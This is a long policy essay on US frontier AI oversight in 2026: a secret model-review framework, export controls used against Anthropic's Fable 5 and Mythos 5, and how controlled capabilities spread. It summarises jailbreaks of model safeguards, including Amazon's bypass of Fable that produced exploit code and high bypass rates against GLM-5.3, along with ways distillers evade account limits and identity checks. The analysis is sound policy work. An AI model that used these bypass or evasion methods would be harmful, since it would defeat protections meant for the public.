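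That month, more than two dozen organisations from the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework, according to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026). On 29 September the White House instead announced another executive order, on "super intelligence", and an accord with AI companies. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised working with the companies rather than regulating them. Two weeks later the framework was still unpublished, and the unknowns listed in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) included which models it covers and who has access to it.

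### The objection to secret rules

A developer that wants to comply has trouble finding out whether it needs to, because the cyber threshold is secret and the reported definition depends on two vague phrases. The developer can ask, but the order doesn't entitle it to an answer. An unexpected review could seriously disrupt its plans, because leading developers release models so often. Astra appeared eight weeks after Sol became public, so a 30-day review would take up more than half of that time.

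Congress and the courts have trouble checking the officials. Before the August meeting, five Democratic senators wrote to the White House to ask what standards it used to evaluate models. Members of Congress can read secret documents, but they cannot discuss them in public, where voters and rival companies could dispute the government's account. Going to court is also difficult because, under Section 5, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. According to Tillipman, a company that loses a federal contract could challenge the visible terms of the competition, but not necessarily the secret benchmark behind them.

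Secrecy also makes it easier for officials to favour one company or punish another. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, gives two hypothetical examples. Officials could give the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election and refuse it to the Democrats. Or they could hold back one company's model while approving a model from a rival in which the president's family had invested.

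No evidence suggests that either has happened, but the government has its own interests in these companies. In July, Altman confirmed that OpenAI and the administration were discussing a possible government stake in the company. If they agreed, officials would review models from both a company the government partly owned and that company's competitors. The administration was also in litigation with Anthropic, which it had designated a supply chain risk after a contract dispute. A court temporarily blocked that designation.

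Officials might also use the review to influence what models tell their users. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, points to China, where regulators withheld approval until they were satisfied with a model's ideology as well as its safety. An American official could privately ask a company to change a model's political answers, and the company would have little reason to reveal the request if it wanted its release approved. The First Amendment would probably forbid such a demand, but nobody could challenge it in court without knowing about it.

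Small laboratories are the last to learn the framework's terms. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, notes that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. This has little effect on most small companies for now, since sources told Axios that many with less advanced systems would probably fall outside the framework. It matters more for a company about to catch up with the leaders. It might first learn the details just before a launch, while the leaders helped shape them.

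### What secrecy protects

Secrecy prevents adversaries from working out which exploits the government can detect, as Tech Policy Press explains. It also makes it harder for developers to cheat. Tillipman, who criticises the scheme, agrees that the test set should stay confidential and expects developers to game a published one almost immediately.

This is a good reason to hide the test questions, but a much weaker reason to hide the rest. A university can keep an exam paper secret and still publish the pass mark, the length of the exam and the appeals procedure. A published threshold would give developers something to aim below, as the export rules did when Nvidia designed the A800. But Nvidia could calculate a chip's score in advance, whereas a developer that hasn't seen the questions can only guess how its model will score.

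Supporters can also reply that companies don't need the protections of a licensing law because participation is voluntary. Companies can refuse unpublished terms they dislike, and those that accept get closer cooperation with security agencies. Confidentiality may encourage companies to discuss their models' weaknesses more openly. The strength of this reply depends on what would happen to a company that refused.

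### Is the review voluntary?

Review is legally voluntary, so a developer that released a covered model without it would not violate the order. Just Security argues that the administration could not have required a permit without authority from Congress, and that the courts would have quickly blocked an attempt.

However, the disclaimer applies only to section 3, and section 5 leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls, which led Anthropic to withdraw two models. The Center for American Progress sees the move as an implicit threat to every later developer. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) calls the review "not-so 'voluntary'". Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Yicai that a company cannot refuse once the White House decides that its model is a security risk.

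OpenAI's behaviour is mixed evidence for this view. The company promised to give the government early access within days of the signing. Axios' source said OpenAI had been working with officials on GPT-5.6 since before Anthropic withdrew its models, so fear of export controls can't fully explain its cooperation. But OpenAI had planned to open Sol to everyone at once, and two weeks after seeing what happened to Anthropic, it accepted a restriction that it publicly disliked. Since Sol and Astra both went through a review, neither shows what would happen to a developer that refused one.

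Tillipman describes how government purchasing could apply pressure more slowly. Federal agencies generally can't test a frontier model's cyber capabilities themselves, so they would gladly rely on the government's review. At first, an agency choosing between two suppliers might give extra points to the one whose model had been reviewed. Later, it might accept bids only from suppliers with reviewed models. FedRAMP, a security programme for cloud services, developed similarly. It began as guidance to agencies, soon became a practical condition of selling to the government, and eventually became law.

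Developers without federal contracts can also face this pressure. A software firm that uses someone else's model in its government work may have to demand certain commitments from the model's developer. The Department of Energy already has a contract clause on "unbiased" AI that binds subcontractors at every level. Three days after the order, the president also issued a memorandum directing defence and intelligence agencies to end contracts, where lawful, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's AI policies.

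This part of the argument is a forecast, and Tillipman gives no example of an agency that has made the frontier review a condition of a contract. It is plausible, though, because the leading developers already sell to the government and want to sell more.

The scheme therefore looks like a de facto licence for the few companies with the strongest closed models, at least when officials are worried about a particular model. For most other developers it is voluntary or irrelevant. A formal licensing law would probably be better for the companies in one respect, because it would normally include published criteria, a deadline for decisions and a way to appeal. Officials now have much of the power of a licensing authority without these limits.

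### Secret questions with public rules

Several critics would keep the tests secret and publish the rules around them. Tillipman proposes that CAISI publish a common method and that accredited outside assessors carry out the tests under secure conditions. The NSA would supply threat details in a confidential annex. The Center for American Progress would let the government temporarily restrict a model, but only with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that nobody should have to accept high-stakes AI on faith in institutions, without evidence they can verify.

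| | Present scheme | Possible compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Which models need review | Secret threshold and undefined terms | Published trigger, which officials update regularly |
| Test questions | Secret | Secret, apart from a few old examples |
| Time limit | 30 days of government access, but no limit on a request to delay public release | A fixed period, after which the developer may release the model unless officials formally object |
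| Early users | Officials and the developer choose them privately | Officials and the developer choose them by published criteria |
| Appeal | None in the order | A second test, then a court |

A second test would let a developer challenge a result without seeing the questions. Suppose a model is covered if it completes at least 40% of a benchmark's 200 tasks. A model that can complete 37% of such tasks on average would still reach 40% about one time in five by luck. If a different assessor had to confirm the result with 200 new tasks, the chance of wrongly covering the model would fall to about 4%.

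But a second test would also let through more of the dangerous models. A model with a true success rate of 43% would get through about 18% of the time with one test and about 32% with two. Officials could compensate by setting the trigger somewhat below the level that worries them.

The deadline needs an exception for a serious danger that officials discover on the last day. They could then ask a judge with a security clearance for a short extension, and would have to show the evidence to the judge and the developer's cleared staff. Officials approved Sol's public release within two weeks of the preview, so a 30-day limit seems realistic for most models.

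The White House could publish the trigger, the deadline and the criteria for early users without a new law, since of these the order requires only the cyber threshold to be secret. A right of appeal that binds the government would probably need an act of Congress, because a president who grants one by executive order can revoke it the same way.

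## Export licences for model weights and for use of a model

When the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it relied on export-control law, not on the new review order. A wilful violation of that law can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. The law clearly covers sending a controlled file abroad, but it is much less clear that a company exports anything when a foreigner queries a hosted model and gets an answer. If that counts as an export, the government needs no new act of Congress to require licences for the use of American models.

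### Exports, deemed exports and "is informed" letters

Under the Export Administration Regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers, an export is any "actual shipment or transmission out of the United States". A company that sends model weights over the internet from San Francisco to a data centre in London exports them, just as it would by posting a hard drive. Whether it needs a licence depends on the item, the destination and the use.

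A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a "foreign person" inside the United States. Foreign persons are, broadly, people who are neither American citizens nor permanent residents, and organisations incorporated outside the country. If an engineer in California shows controlled source code to a Canadian colleague in the same office, the law treats this as an export to Canada. The rule does not cover object code, the machine-readable form of a program.

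A deemed export requires someone to "release" technology or source code. This can mean letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology, or passing it on in speech or writing. Much of the dispute about hosted models is over what "release" means.

Companies normally check published rules to see whether they need a licence, but officials can also send one company a private "is informed" letter requiring a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement takes effect immediately, without public comment. In August 2022, the US Commerce Department used such a letter to require Nvidia to get a licence before selling A100 and H100 chips to China, about six weeks before it published the wider chip rule. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that these letters often precede public restrictions,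 but calls the breadth of the letter to Anthropic unprecedented.

### The Diffusion Rule's control on weights

The United States had already tried to control model weights in a more conventional way. In January 2025, in its last week in office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the control list. This entry covered the weights of closed models (those whose developers have not published the weights) trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. A company would have needed a licence to send these weights to any country, and officials would normally have refused it.

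The rule had three main exemptions. It did not cover published weights, since anyone could already download them. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model, because a foreign government would gain little from obtaining their weights when it could download a better model. This exemption would have covered more closed models as open models improved. Finally, companies headquartered in the United States or 18 close partner countries could move weights among most destinations without an individual licence.

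The rule also covered model versions that someone had trained further or compressed, and weights produced abroad in data centres that used controlled American chips. Otherwise, a developer could have avoided the rule by training the model in another country.

The rule controlled copies of the weights and not access to a hosted model, so foreign customers could still have used one. A developer could have kept the weights in Virginia and served users in Jakarta without a licence. This scope was sensible if the main fear was that a foreign government would run a model without safeguards, but it did nothing to stop a foreign hacker from using a hosted model through an ordinary account.

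On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the requirements were due to take effect, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. Commerce argued that the rule would have stifled innovation. The provision on foreign-made weights was still in the published regulations in August 2026, but companies never had to comply with it. The rule therefore provides no evidence of how well licensing for weights would work. Like other rules with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, it would also not have covered most of Anthropic's 2026 models.

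### Eighteen days in June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners, for defensive security.

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and hosts its models, then found a way round Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Their report reached the government.

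On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, quotes the main demand, which was that Anthropic apply for an "individually-validated license" before exporting either model to any destination or giving it to any foreign person, wherever that person was. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

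Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and talks continued for almost two weeks. On 26 June, Lutnick exempted certain organisations from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that he attached a list of these organisations to a second letter. The exemption also covered foreign employees of the organisations and of Anthropic. Fable 5 remained unavailable.

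Commerce withdrew the requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In return, according to Baran (2026) in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and report them, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how to release current and future models. Lutnick reserved the right to restore the controls if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. The agreement gave the government influence over the release of future models, which was much more than it needed to repair one flaw in Fable's safeguards.

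### How dangerous was the bypass?

Lutnick's letter gave legal grounds but not the facts behind them. He cited a power to control exports that might help foreign military intelligence, and another to impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The government did not explain publicly how Fable met either description.

The former White House adviser David Sacks gave the fullest version of the administration's case, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. Sacks said that a trusted partner of both the administration and Anthropic had demonstrated the bypass, and that Anthropic had refused the administration's request to fix it or withdraw the model. He said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and presented the export controls as a reluctant last resort.

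Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the night of the shutdown, described a much smaller problem. The company said it had received only verbal evidence from the government, and that the bypass technique essentially consisted of asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. It said the flaws it had seen in a demonstration were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass.

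Anthropic's later tests supported this account. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws that, according to Amazon's report, Fable had found. Every model Anthropic tried, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year, could also write the one exploit demonstration.

Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatories within two days, including the chief executive of the security firm Sophos and the computer scientist Paul Vixie. The signatories argued that the order deprived defenders of a good tool while attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

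Stamos gave more detail in an interview, *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* (Hendrix, 2026). He said Amazon had got Fable to find individual flaws and write proof-of-concept code, which security teams use every day to show that a flaw is real. Mythos was special because it could search an enormous program for hours and then combine several flaws into a working attack, and Amazon did not claim to have got Fable to do that. GPT-5.5 had no comparable filter, so no bypass was needed to get it to do what Amazon had asked of Fable.

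Stamos's comparison covers what the bypass produced, not everything the model could do. Fable and Mythos share an underlying model, so officials could reasonably worry that a better bypass might have given the public something close to Mythos. But that danger already existed when Fable was released, after the American government, the UK AI Security Institute and others had spent weeks testing its safeguards. Amazon's result was weak evidence that the danger had grown. According to Anthropic, government researchers who later tested the old and new safeguards agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On the public evidence, Stamos has the better case, though the government may have had information it did not share.

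The government's choice of target also raised suspicions. It reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber capabilities, and it was already fighting Anthropic in court over the Pentagon's supply-chain designation. Senator Mark Warner questioned in CyberScoop whether the order was based on objective security concerns.

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also interrupts ordinary programming and debugging more often. If Stamos is right that the blocked behaviour was harmless, users put up with those interruptions for very little gain in security.

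### Does a foreign user receive an export?

Whether a licence is needed depends on what the foreign person receives. The table shows the most likely answer under current regulations, assuming that the weights or the information are controlled.

| What the foreign person gets | Outside the United States | Inside the United States |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | Export | Deemed export, if weights count as technology |
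| Use of a hosted model | Doubtful | Doubtful |
| An answer that contains controlled technical information | Probably an export | Probably a deemed export |

Copying model weights to a foreign server is easy to classify as an export because a file leaves the country. Showing the weights to a foreign employee in California is a little harder to classify. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, direct access to weights is probably a release of technology. But weights also resemble object code, which the deemed-export rule excludes. The government might want to draw that comparison in a First Amendment case, which could weaken its argument that the rule covers weights.

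Whether the model itself counts as technology is also uncertain. Like any controlled technology, it would have to be needed for some other item. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, points out that Lutnick did not name that item. The regulations do include "models" among their examples of technology, but the word has been there since at least 1996, so it was almost certainly not written with language models in mind.

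Even if the model is controlled technology, a customer who sends it a prompt receives text and never sees the weights, architecture or source code, which stay on the provider's servers. It is difficult to describe this as an inspection that "reveals" the technology. When the Bureau of Industry and Security adopted the current definitions in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), it also explained that theoretical or potential access is not a release.

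BIS had taken a similar view of cloud services for years. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it said that remote use of software is not an export, provided the customer does not receive the underlying technology or source code. These opinions were still on the BIS website in June 2026. BIS can change its position, but a private letter to one company is an odd way to abandon one that the whole industry has relied on.

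A House bill also suggests that many members doubted BIS could already regulate remote access to controlled items. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would authorize BIS to do so. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. It is weaker evidence than the regulations, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm a power that already exists, and one chamber cannot settle what an earlier Congress meant.

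The government's best reply is probably that a foreign laboratory could use distillation to copy some of a model's abilities without seeing its weights. Anthropic has accused Chinese developers of doing this, so it would have difficulty denying that using a model can transfer capability.

Harvard Law Review responds by comparing models to ordinary software. A skilled engineer can laboriously work backwards from object code to something like the source code, yet the regulations exclude object code from deemed exports. If giving someone object code isn't a release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every conversation with a model one. The comparison is less useful for customers abroad, because sending object code out of the country does count as an export, although a hosted model sends them no code.

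The distillation argument is also a poor justification for the order. Distillation takes a huge number of answers, but Lutnick's letter would have required a licence for a single question from a Canadian lawyer. A rule against collecting answers in bulk would address the danger much better, and a provider can count requests far more easily than it can verify its users' nationality.

### Controlling the answers

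Another theory treats the model's answer as the controlled item and almost entirely avoids the word "release". If a user in Moscow asks for help with a missile guidance system and the model supplies a detailed design, controlled information has left the United States. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that existing law covers such answers because it controls information by content, whether an engineer or a model wrote it.

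The Law Reform Institute tested whether public models would give out information controlled by American arms-export rules. Working with an expert on those rules, it asked models from four leading US developers straightforward questions about several kinds of military equipment. Each model gave information that the rules would probably control in at least one category. The testers did not try to bypass any safeguards. They also did not build anything to check whether the answers were correct, so the test did not show that a weapons engineer could rely on them.

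Export rules exempt published information, which covers much of what a model has learned. But a model can combine scattered facts into a design that nobody has published, and giving that design privately to one customer does not publish it. The provider would probably be the exporter, since it decides who can use the model and with what safeguards. Civil penalties apply even to unintentional violations, so a provider could be liable even if a user got around those safeguards.

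If export controls were applied literally to every answer a model gives, providers could not comply. Experts can need hours to decide whether one technical document is controlled. If each answer took two hours to check, a service that gave a million answers a day would need 250,000 experts working eight-hour days. Whether a licence is needed also depends on the reader's nationality and location. The same information might need no licence for a Canadian in Canada, need one for a South African in the United States, and be prohibited for a Russian in Russia.

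American export rules cover some technology for developing "intrusion software", which is designed to evade a computer's defences, but exempt information that people share to report or repair a flaw. A proof-of-concept exploit may be covered or exempt depending on who asked for it and why, and the provider of a hosted model usually has to rely on what the user says about both.

The Just Security article recommends strict rules for the most sensitive subjects and looser rules for others. It also recommends that officials consider whether foreign models offer the same information. Providers already block some subjects with classifiers, so subject-based rules would extend an existing practice. Such rules are a more promising basis for export controls than a ban on access, because they target the harmful information and leave foreign customers free to use the model for everything else.

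But the theory does little to justify the June order. Rozenshtein thinks dangerous answers arguably count as technology, but says a ban on all foreign access would still require evidence that Anthropic's filters were inadequate. Lutnick's letter imposed the licence requirement on the two models without identifying any kind of answer that needed control.

### Lutnick's authority and the Legion lawsuit

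Even if access is an export, Lutnick had to show that he could restrict it on the grounds he chose. The regulation on military intelligence applies to certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave Commerce a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but it knows of no precedent for using this regulation against every foreign person, which would include people with no obvious connection to military intelligence, such as a Canadian working on legal software.

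The power over emerging technology has no such list of countries, but using it normally involves consulting other agencies and the public. On 18 June, two Republican and two Democratic members of the House asked Lutnick whether he had followed that process. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the "Claude Mythos 5"* (2026), they also asked whether Commerce had tested other models against the same standard and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted. Three of the four, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, sponsored that summer's AI bills.

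The Treasury already restricts some cloud services to Russia under sanctions law, but that law may not be a better fit for controlling the use of a model. It bars the president from controlling "informational materials", which may include a model's answers, and Commerce cannot simply use the Treasury's powers.

Anthropic did not challenge the order in court. It had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public and was trying to restore its service, so it had good reasons to negotiate. Its customer Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that builds software for lawyers on Anthropic's models, sued instead. The company is American, but its developers include Canadians working in Canada. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), it filed its complaint in Washington on 23 June and described the harm as "immediate, irreparable,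 and existential".

Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek a temporary block on it. The Export Control Reform Act shields most Commerce decisions from the usual form of court review, so a challenger generally has to argue that officials exceeded the law or violated the Constitution. Legion's complaint claimed that the order exceeded the act, as MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports. The complaint also argued that Fable was informational material.

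Commerce withdrew the order a week later, before the court had resolved any of this. There appears to be no public report of a ruling since. Courts usually dismiss a case once the restriction being challenged is gone, though Legion could reply that Lutnick had reserved the right to restore the controls. Without a ruling, Commerce can claim the same authority in its next letter, and the next developer will have no better idea whether a court would uphold it.

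### Why Anthropic switched off everyone

The order showed how quickly a government can stop the use of a hosted model. Fortune (2026) had reported the shutdown by 12:25 a.m., about seven hours after Anthropic received the letter. Anthropic did not have to find copies of the model or persuade customers to delete them. It controlled all the accounts, so nobody could ignore the order and keep using the model.

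But Anthropic could not carry out the order as written. A provider may know a customer's email address, payment card and approximate location, but none of these reveals nationality. Judging by location could misclassify both an American on holiday in Paris and a Canadian in Seattle. Business customers are even harder to check, because Anthropic might see only Legion's account and would need Legion to say which of its developers were Canadian. A company that had built Fable into a public website would also have to check the nationality of its visitors.

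Anthropic could have required passports, as it does for security professionals who want fewer restrictions. At up to $2 a check, verifying 100 million people would cost up to $200 million, and it would take longer than an evening. Passport checks would also misclassify the roughly 13 million permanent residents of the United States, who hold foreign passports but are not foreign persons under the export rules, so they would need to show a second document.

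The exemption of 26 June was much easier to apply because it named organisations and covered their foreign staff. Anthropic could turn on access for each organisation's account without checking users' nationalities. Future orders would be more practical if they took this form from the start. The government could restrict a model to approved organisations, or block particular accounts, locations or kinds of request. An order limited to the countries in the military-intelligence regulation would also have been simpler, but Anthropic already refused customers in China and Russia, and a competent spy can use a front company elsewhere.

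The order was so broad that it also cut off people the government had no reason to fear. The UK AI Security Institute lost access while it was evaluating the models. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers, some of whom may have been the best people to fix the safeguards. Anyone who wanted the kind of help described in Amazon's report could still get it from GPT-5.5, or from Kimi K2.7 running on hardware that American officials could not switch off.

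## How controlled capabilities spread despite the controls

American officials could not switch off Kimi K2.7 because its developer, Moonshot, had already published the weights. A rival can also gain a model's capabilities by training on its answers, stealing its weights, or waiting until a similar model is cheap to train. Hardly any control will prevent all of these forever, so it makes more sense to ask how long a control delays everyone else.

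Controls delay the spread of a capability only for as long as the fastest remaining route takes. Suppose a thief would need three years to steal a model's weights, but an open-weight model will match the model's capabilities in six months. Better protection against theft would then not extend the delay.

### Published weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor users or withdraw the model. Anyone can also train away the model's refusals, though this is often unnecessary. In tests for the UK AI Security Institute's analysis *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused cyber tasks, but the testers got past the refusals without changing the model.

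In August 2026 Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, announced that it would delay releasing the weights of its open-weight model GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Z.ai would use the delay to test and strengthen the safeguards. Selected security partners could use the model in the meantime, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

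GLM-5.3's safeguards were still weak when its weights were released. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past them 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with safeguards. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. But researchers at Epoch AI met no refusals when they used GLM-5.3 to attack Firefox in an experiment, either from Z.ai or from other companies that host the model.

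Those hosting companies could help control access, because the best open-weight models are too big for most people to run. A model with 3 trillion parameters would fill the memory of 75 H100s. Hosts could check customers and filter requests as the original developers do. An attacker could avoid these checks by renting chips and loading the weights directly, but that takes more money and skill. Smaller models eventually remove the need for that extra money and skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within about a year.

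### How far behind open models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, compares models on an index of general ability. For each open-weight model, he finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high or higher. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out on 4 November 2026, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 64 days earlier. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, only because no better open-weight model had appeared.

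Open-weight models seem to lag further behind closed models in hacking. On a separate index of cyber ability in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, GLM-5.3 scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Other estimates fall between these two lags or close to them.

| Ability tested | Open-weight model | Date of estimate | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
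| General | Average of the best since January 2026 | May 2026 | 4 months |
| General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | December 2026 | 3 months |
| Cyber, short tasks | GLM-5.2 | Summer 2026 | 4 months |
| Cyber, long simulated attacks | GLM-5.2 | Summer 2026 | Almost 7 months |
| Cyber, combined index | GLM-5.3 | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

Timing explains part of the difference between Raschka's figure and Barry's. Barry published in October, before the Kimi K3.1 Pro weights were available, so the cyber lag may have shrunk since. Moonshot removed hacking material from that model's training data, but the model was still good at hacking.

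The gap also varies by subject. Epoch AI, which publishes both the cyber index and the four-month general estimate in the table, found a larger gap in cyber. AISI says that in April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it had ever seen. Open-weight developers could match the leaders' general progress and still need longer to match such a jump.

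Open-weight models lag further behind closed models on some kinds of test than on others. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. This is probably because developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or by accident. AISI also found a larger gap on long tasks than on short ones. In its 32-step simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than its short-task results because it has fewer simulated networks to test on.

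The cyber figure is more useful for policy if the aim is to prevent hacking, and it is shrinking. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, and 4 to 7 months for those it tested in 2026. On one test, GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview, producing working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts compared with Mythos Preview's 56 (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). The GLM-5.3 weights came out less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

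### Distillation

A developer who can't get a model's weights can still train another model on its answers. To distil a hosted model this way, the developer writes a large number of prompts, collects the answers, and throws out the bad ones, for example by running any code they contain to see whether it works. The developer then trains its own model to predict the remaining answers token by token. In the classic version, the new model also learns what probability the old one gave to every possible token. Hosted services usually return only text, so the new model learns less from each answer.

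Training a model on a stronger model's answers can work very well. DeepSeek's January 2025 paper on its R1 model compares two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen. After large-scale reinforcement learning, the model solved 47% of the problems in a mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained it on about 800,000 examples, mostly answers from R1, it solved 72.6%. DeepSeek owned R1, but a competitor could do the same with answers from another company's service.

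Anthropic says this has happened to it. In February 2026 it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected almost half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Outsiders can't check these figures, which come from Anthropic's own logs.

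If each exchange contained 1,000 tokens of useful text, 16 million exchanges would supply 16 billion tokens, about a thousandth of the 15 trillion a large model might learn from in its main training run. Distillation therefore doesn't replace ordinary training, and it works best for a developer that already has a strong model and the chips to train it further.

A limit on each account does little by itself. The sixteen million exchanges, spread over 24,000 accounts, averaged about 670 per account, which a busy programmer could easily exceed. A limit of 100 would have forced the copiers to open 160,000 accounts, but it would also have cut off many honest customers.

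Identity checks seem more promising because a copier needs a new identity for each account. Since April 2025, OpenAI has required organisations to verify themselves with a government-issued ID before using some of its advanced models through its developer interface, and each ID can verify only one organisation every 90 days. Copiers can get around this by buying answers from resellers who have passed the check, so providers also look for groups of accounts that share payment details, send similar prompts or become active at the same times. Some providers show only a summary of a model's reasoning, which gives copiers less to learn from.

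Sources disagree about how much a copier gains from distillation. A White House memorandum of April 2026 said that models made by unauthorised distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this had recently stopped being consistently true, and gave the cyber capabilities of GLM-5.1 as a counterexample. Both could be right, because a distilled model may be worse than the original at first and then overtake it in one field after its developer adds reinforcement learning in that field.

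A restricted release is the most reliable protection against distillation, since a copier can't send millions of prompts to a model that only 50 vetted organisations may use. It delays large-scale copying until the public gets access. Classifiers that block dangerous answers probably extend that delay a little, because they keep the most sensitive material out of the data the copier collects.

### Cheaper training

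Someone who copies nothing can wait for training to become more efficient. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed models that had taken different tests on a single scale of ability. From this they estimated that the number of operations needed to reach a given level falls about sixfold a year. If the yearly gain is g, the time until a model needs only a tenth as many operations is:

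t = ln 10 / ln g

For g = 6, a tenfold drop takes 2.30 / 1.79, or about 1.3 years. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would then take 10²⁵ in early 2028. The true rate is uncertain, and the estimate depends heavily on it.

| Yearly gain | Time for 10²⁶ to fall to 10²⁵ | Operations needed after three years | H100s needed for a four-month run after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | About 930 |
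| 6 times | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10²³ | About 120 |
| 10 times | 1 year | 10²³ | 25 |

The last column starts from the 25,000 H100s that today can perform 10²⁶ operations in nearly four months. A government can find a cluster that size and might notice one of 930 chips, but it has little chance of finding 25 chips in an ordinary office building.

At any of these rates, a fixed compute threshold therefore stops covering a particular dangerous ability within a few years. Hardware limits weaken in the same way. The American remote-access rule allows about 760 H100s without a licence, which is far too few for a run of 10²⁶ operations but enough to finish one of 10²⁵ in about a year. At a sixfold yearly gain, a tenfold lower limit extends the protection against any particular ability by a little over a year, and smuggled chips shorten that protection.

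A regulator could lower the threshold every year, but whether it should depends on what the threshold is for. If the purpose is to keep covering the same ability, the threshold has to fall. At a sixfold annual gain, it would drop below 10²⁴ within three years and cover a great many harmless models. If the purpose is to examine new abilities when they first appear, the threshold should stay close to the largest training runs, which may mean raising it, so a single threshold cannot serve both purposes for long.

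The calculation probably understates the delay for outsiders. It assumes that everyone learns the better methods at once, but leading companies now keep many of theirs secret. Gains measured on huge training runs may also be smaller on modest ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown pointed out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that efficiency helps the leaders as well as those behind them. They expected the developers with the most computing power to usually discover dangerous abilities first, which would give society some time to prepare before those abilities became cheap to develop.

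### Stolen weights

Theft can let a controlled capability spread with almost no delay. A thief gets the complete model without paying to train it, and can remove its refusals as easily as a user of an open-weight model can.

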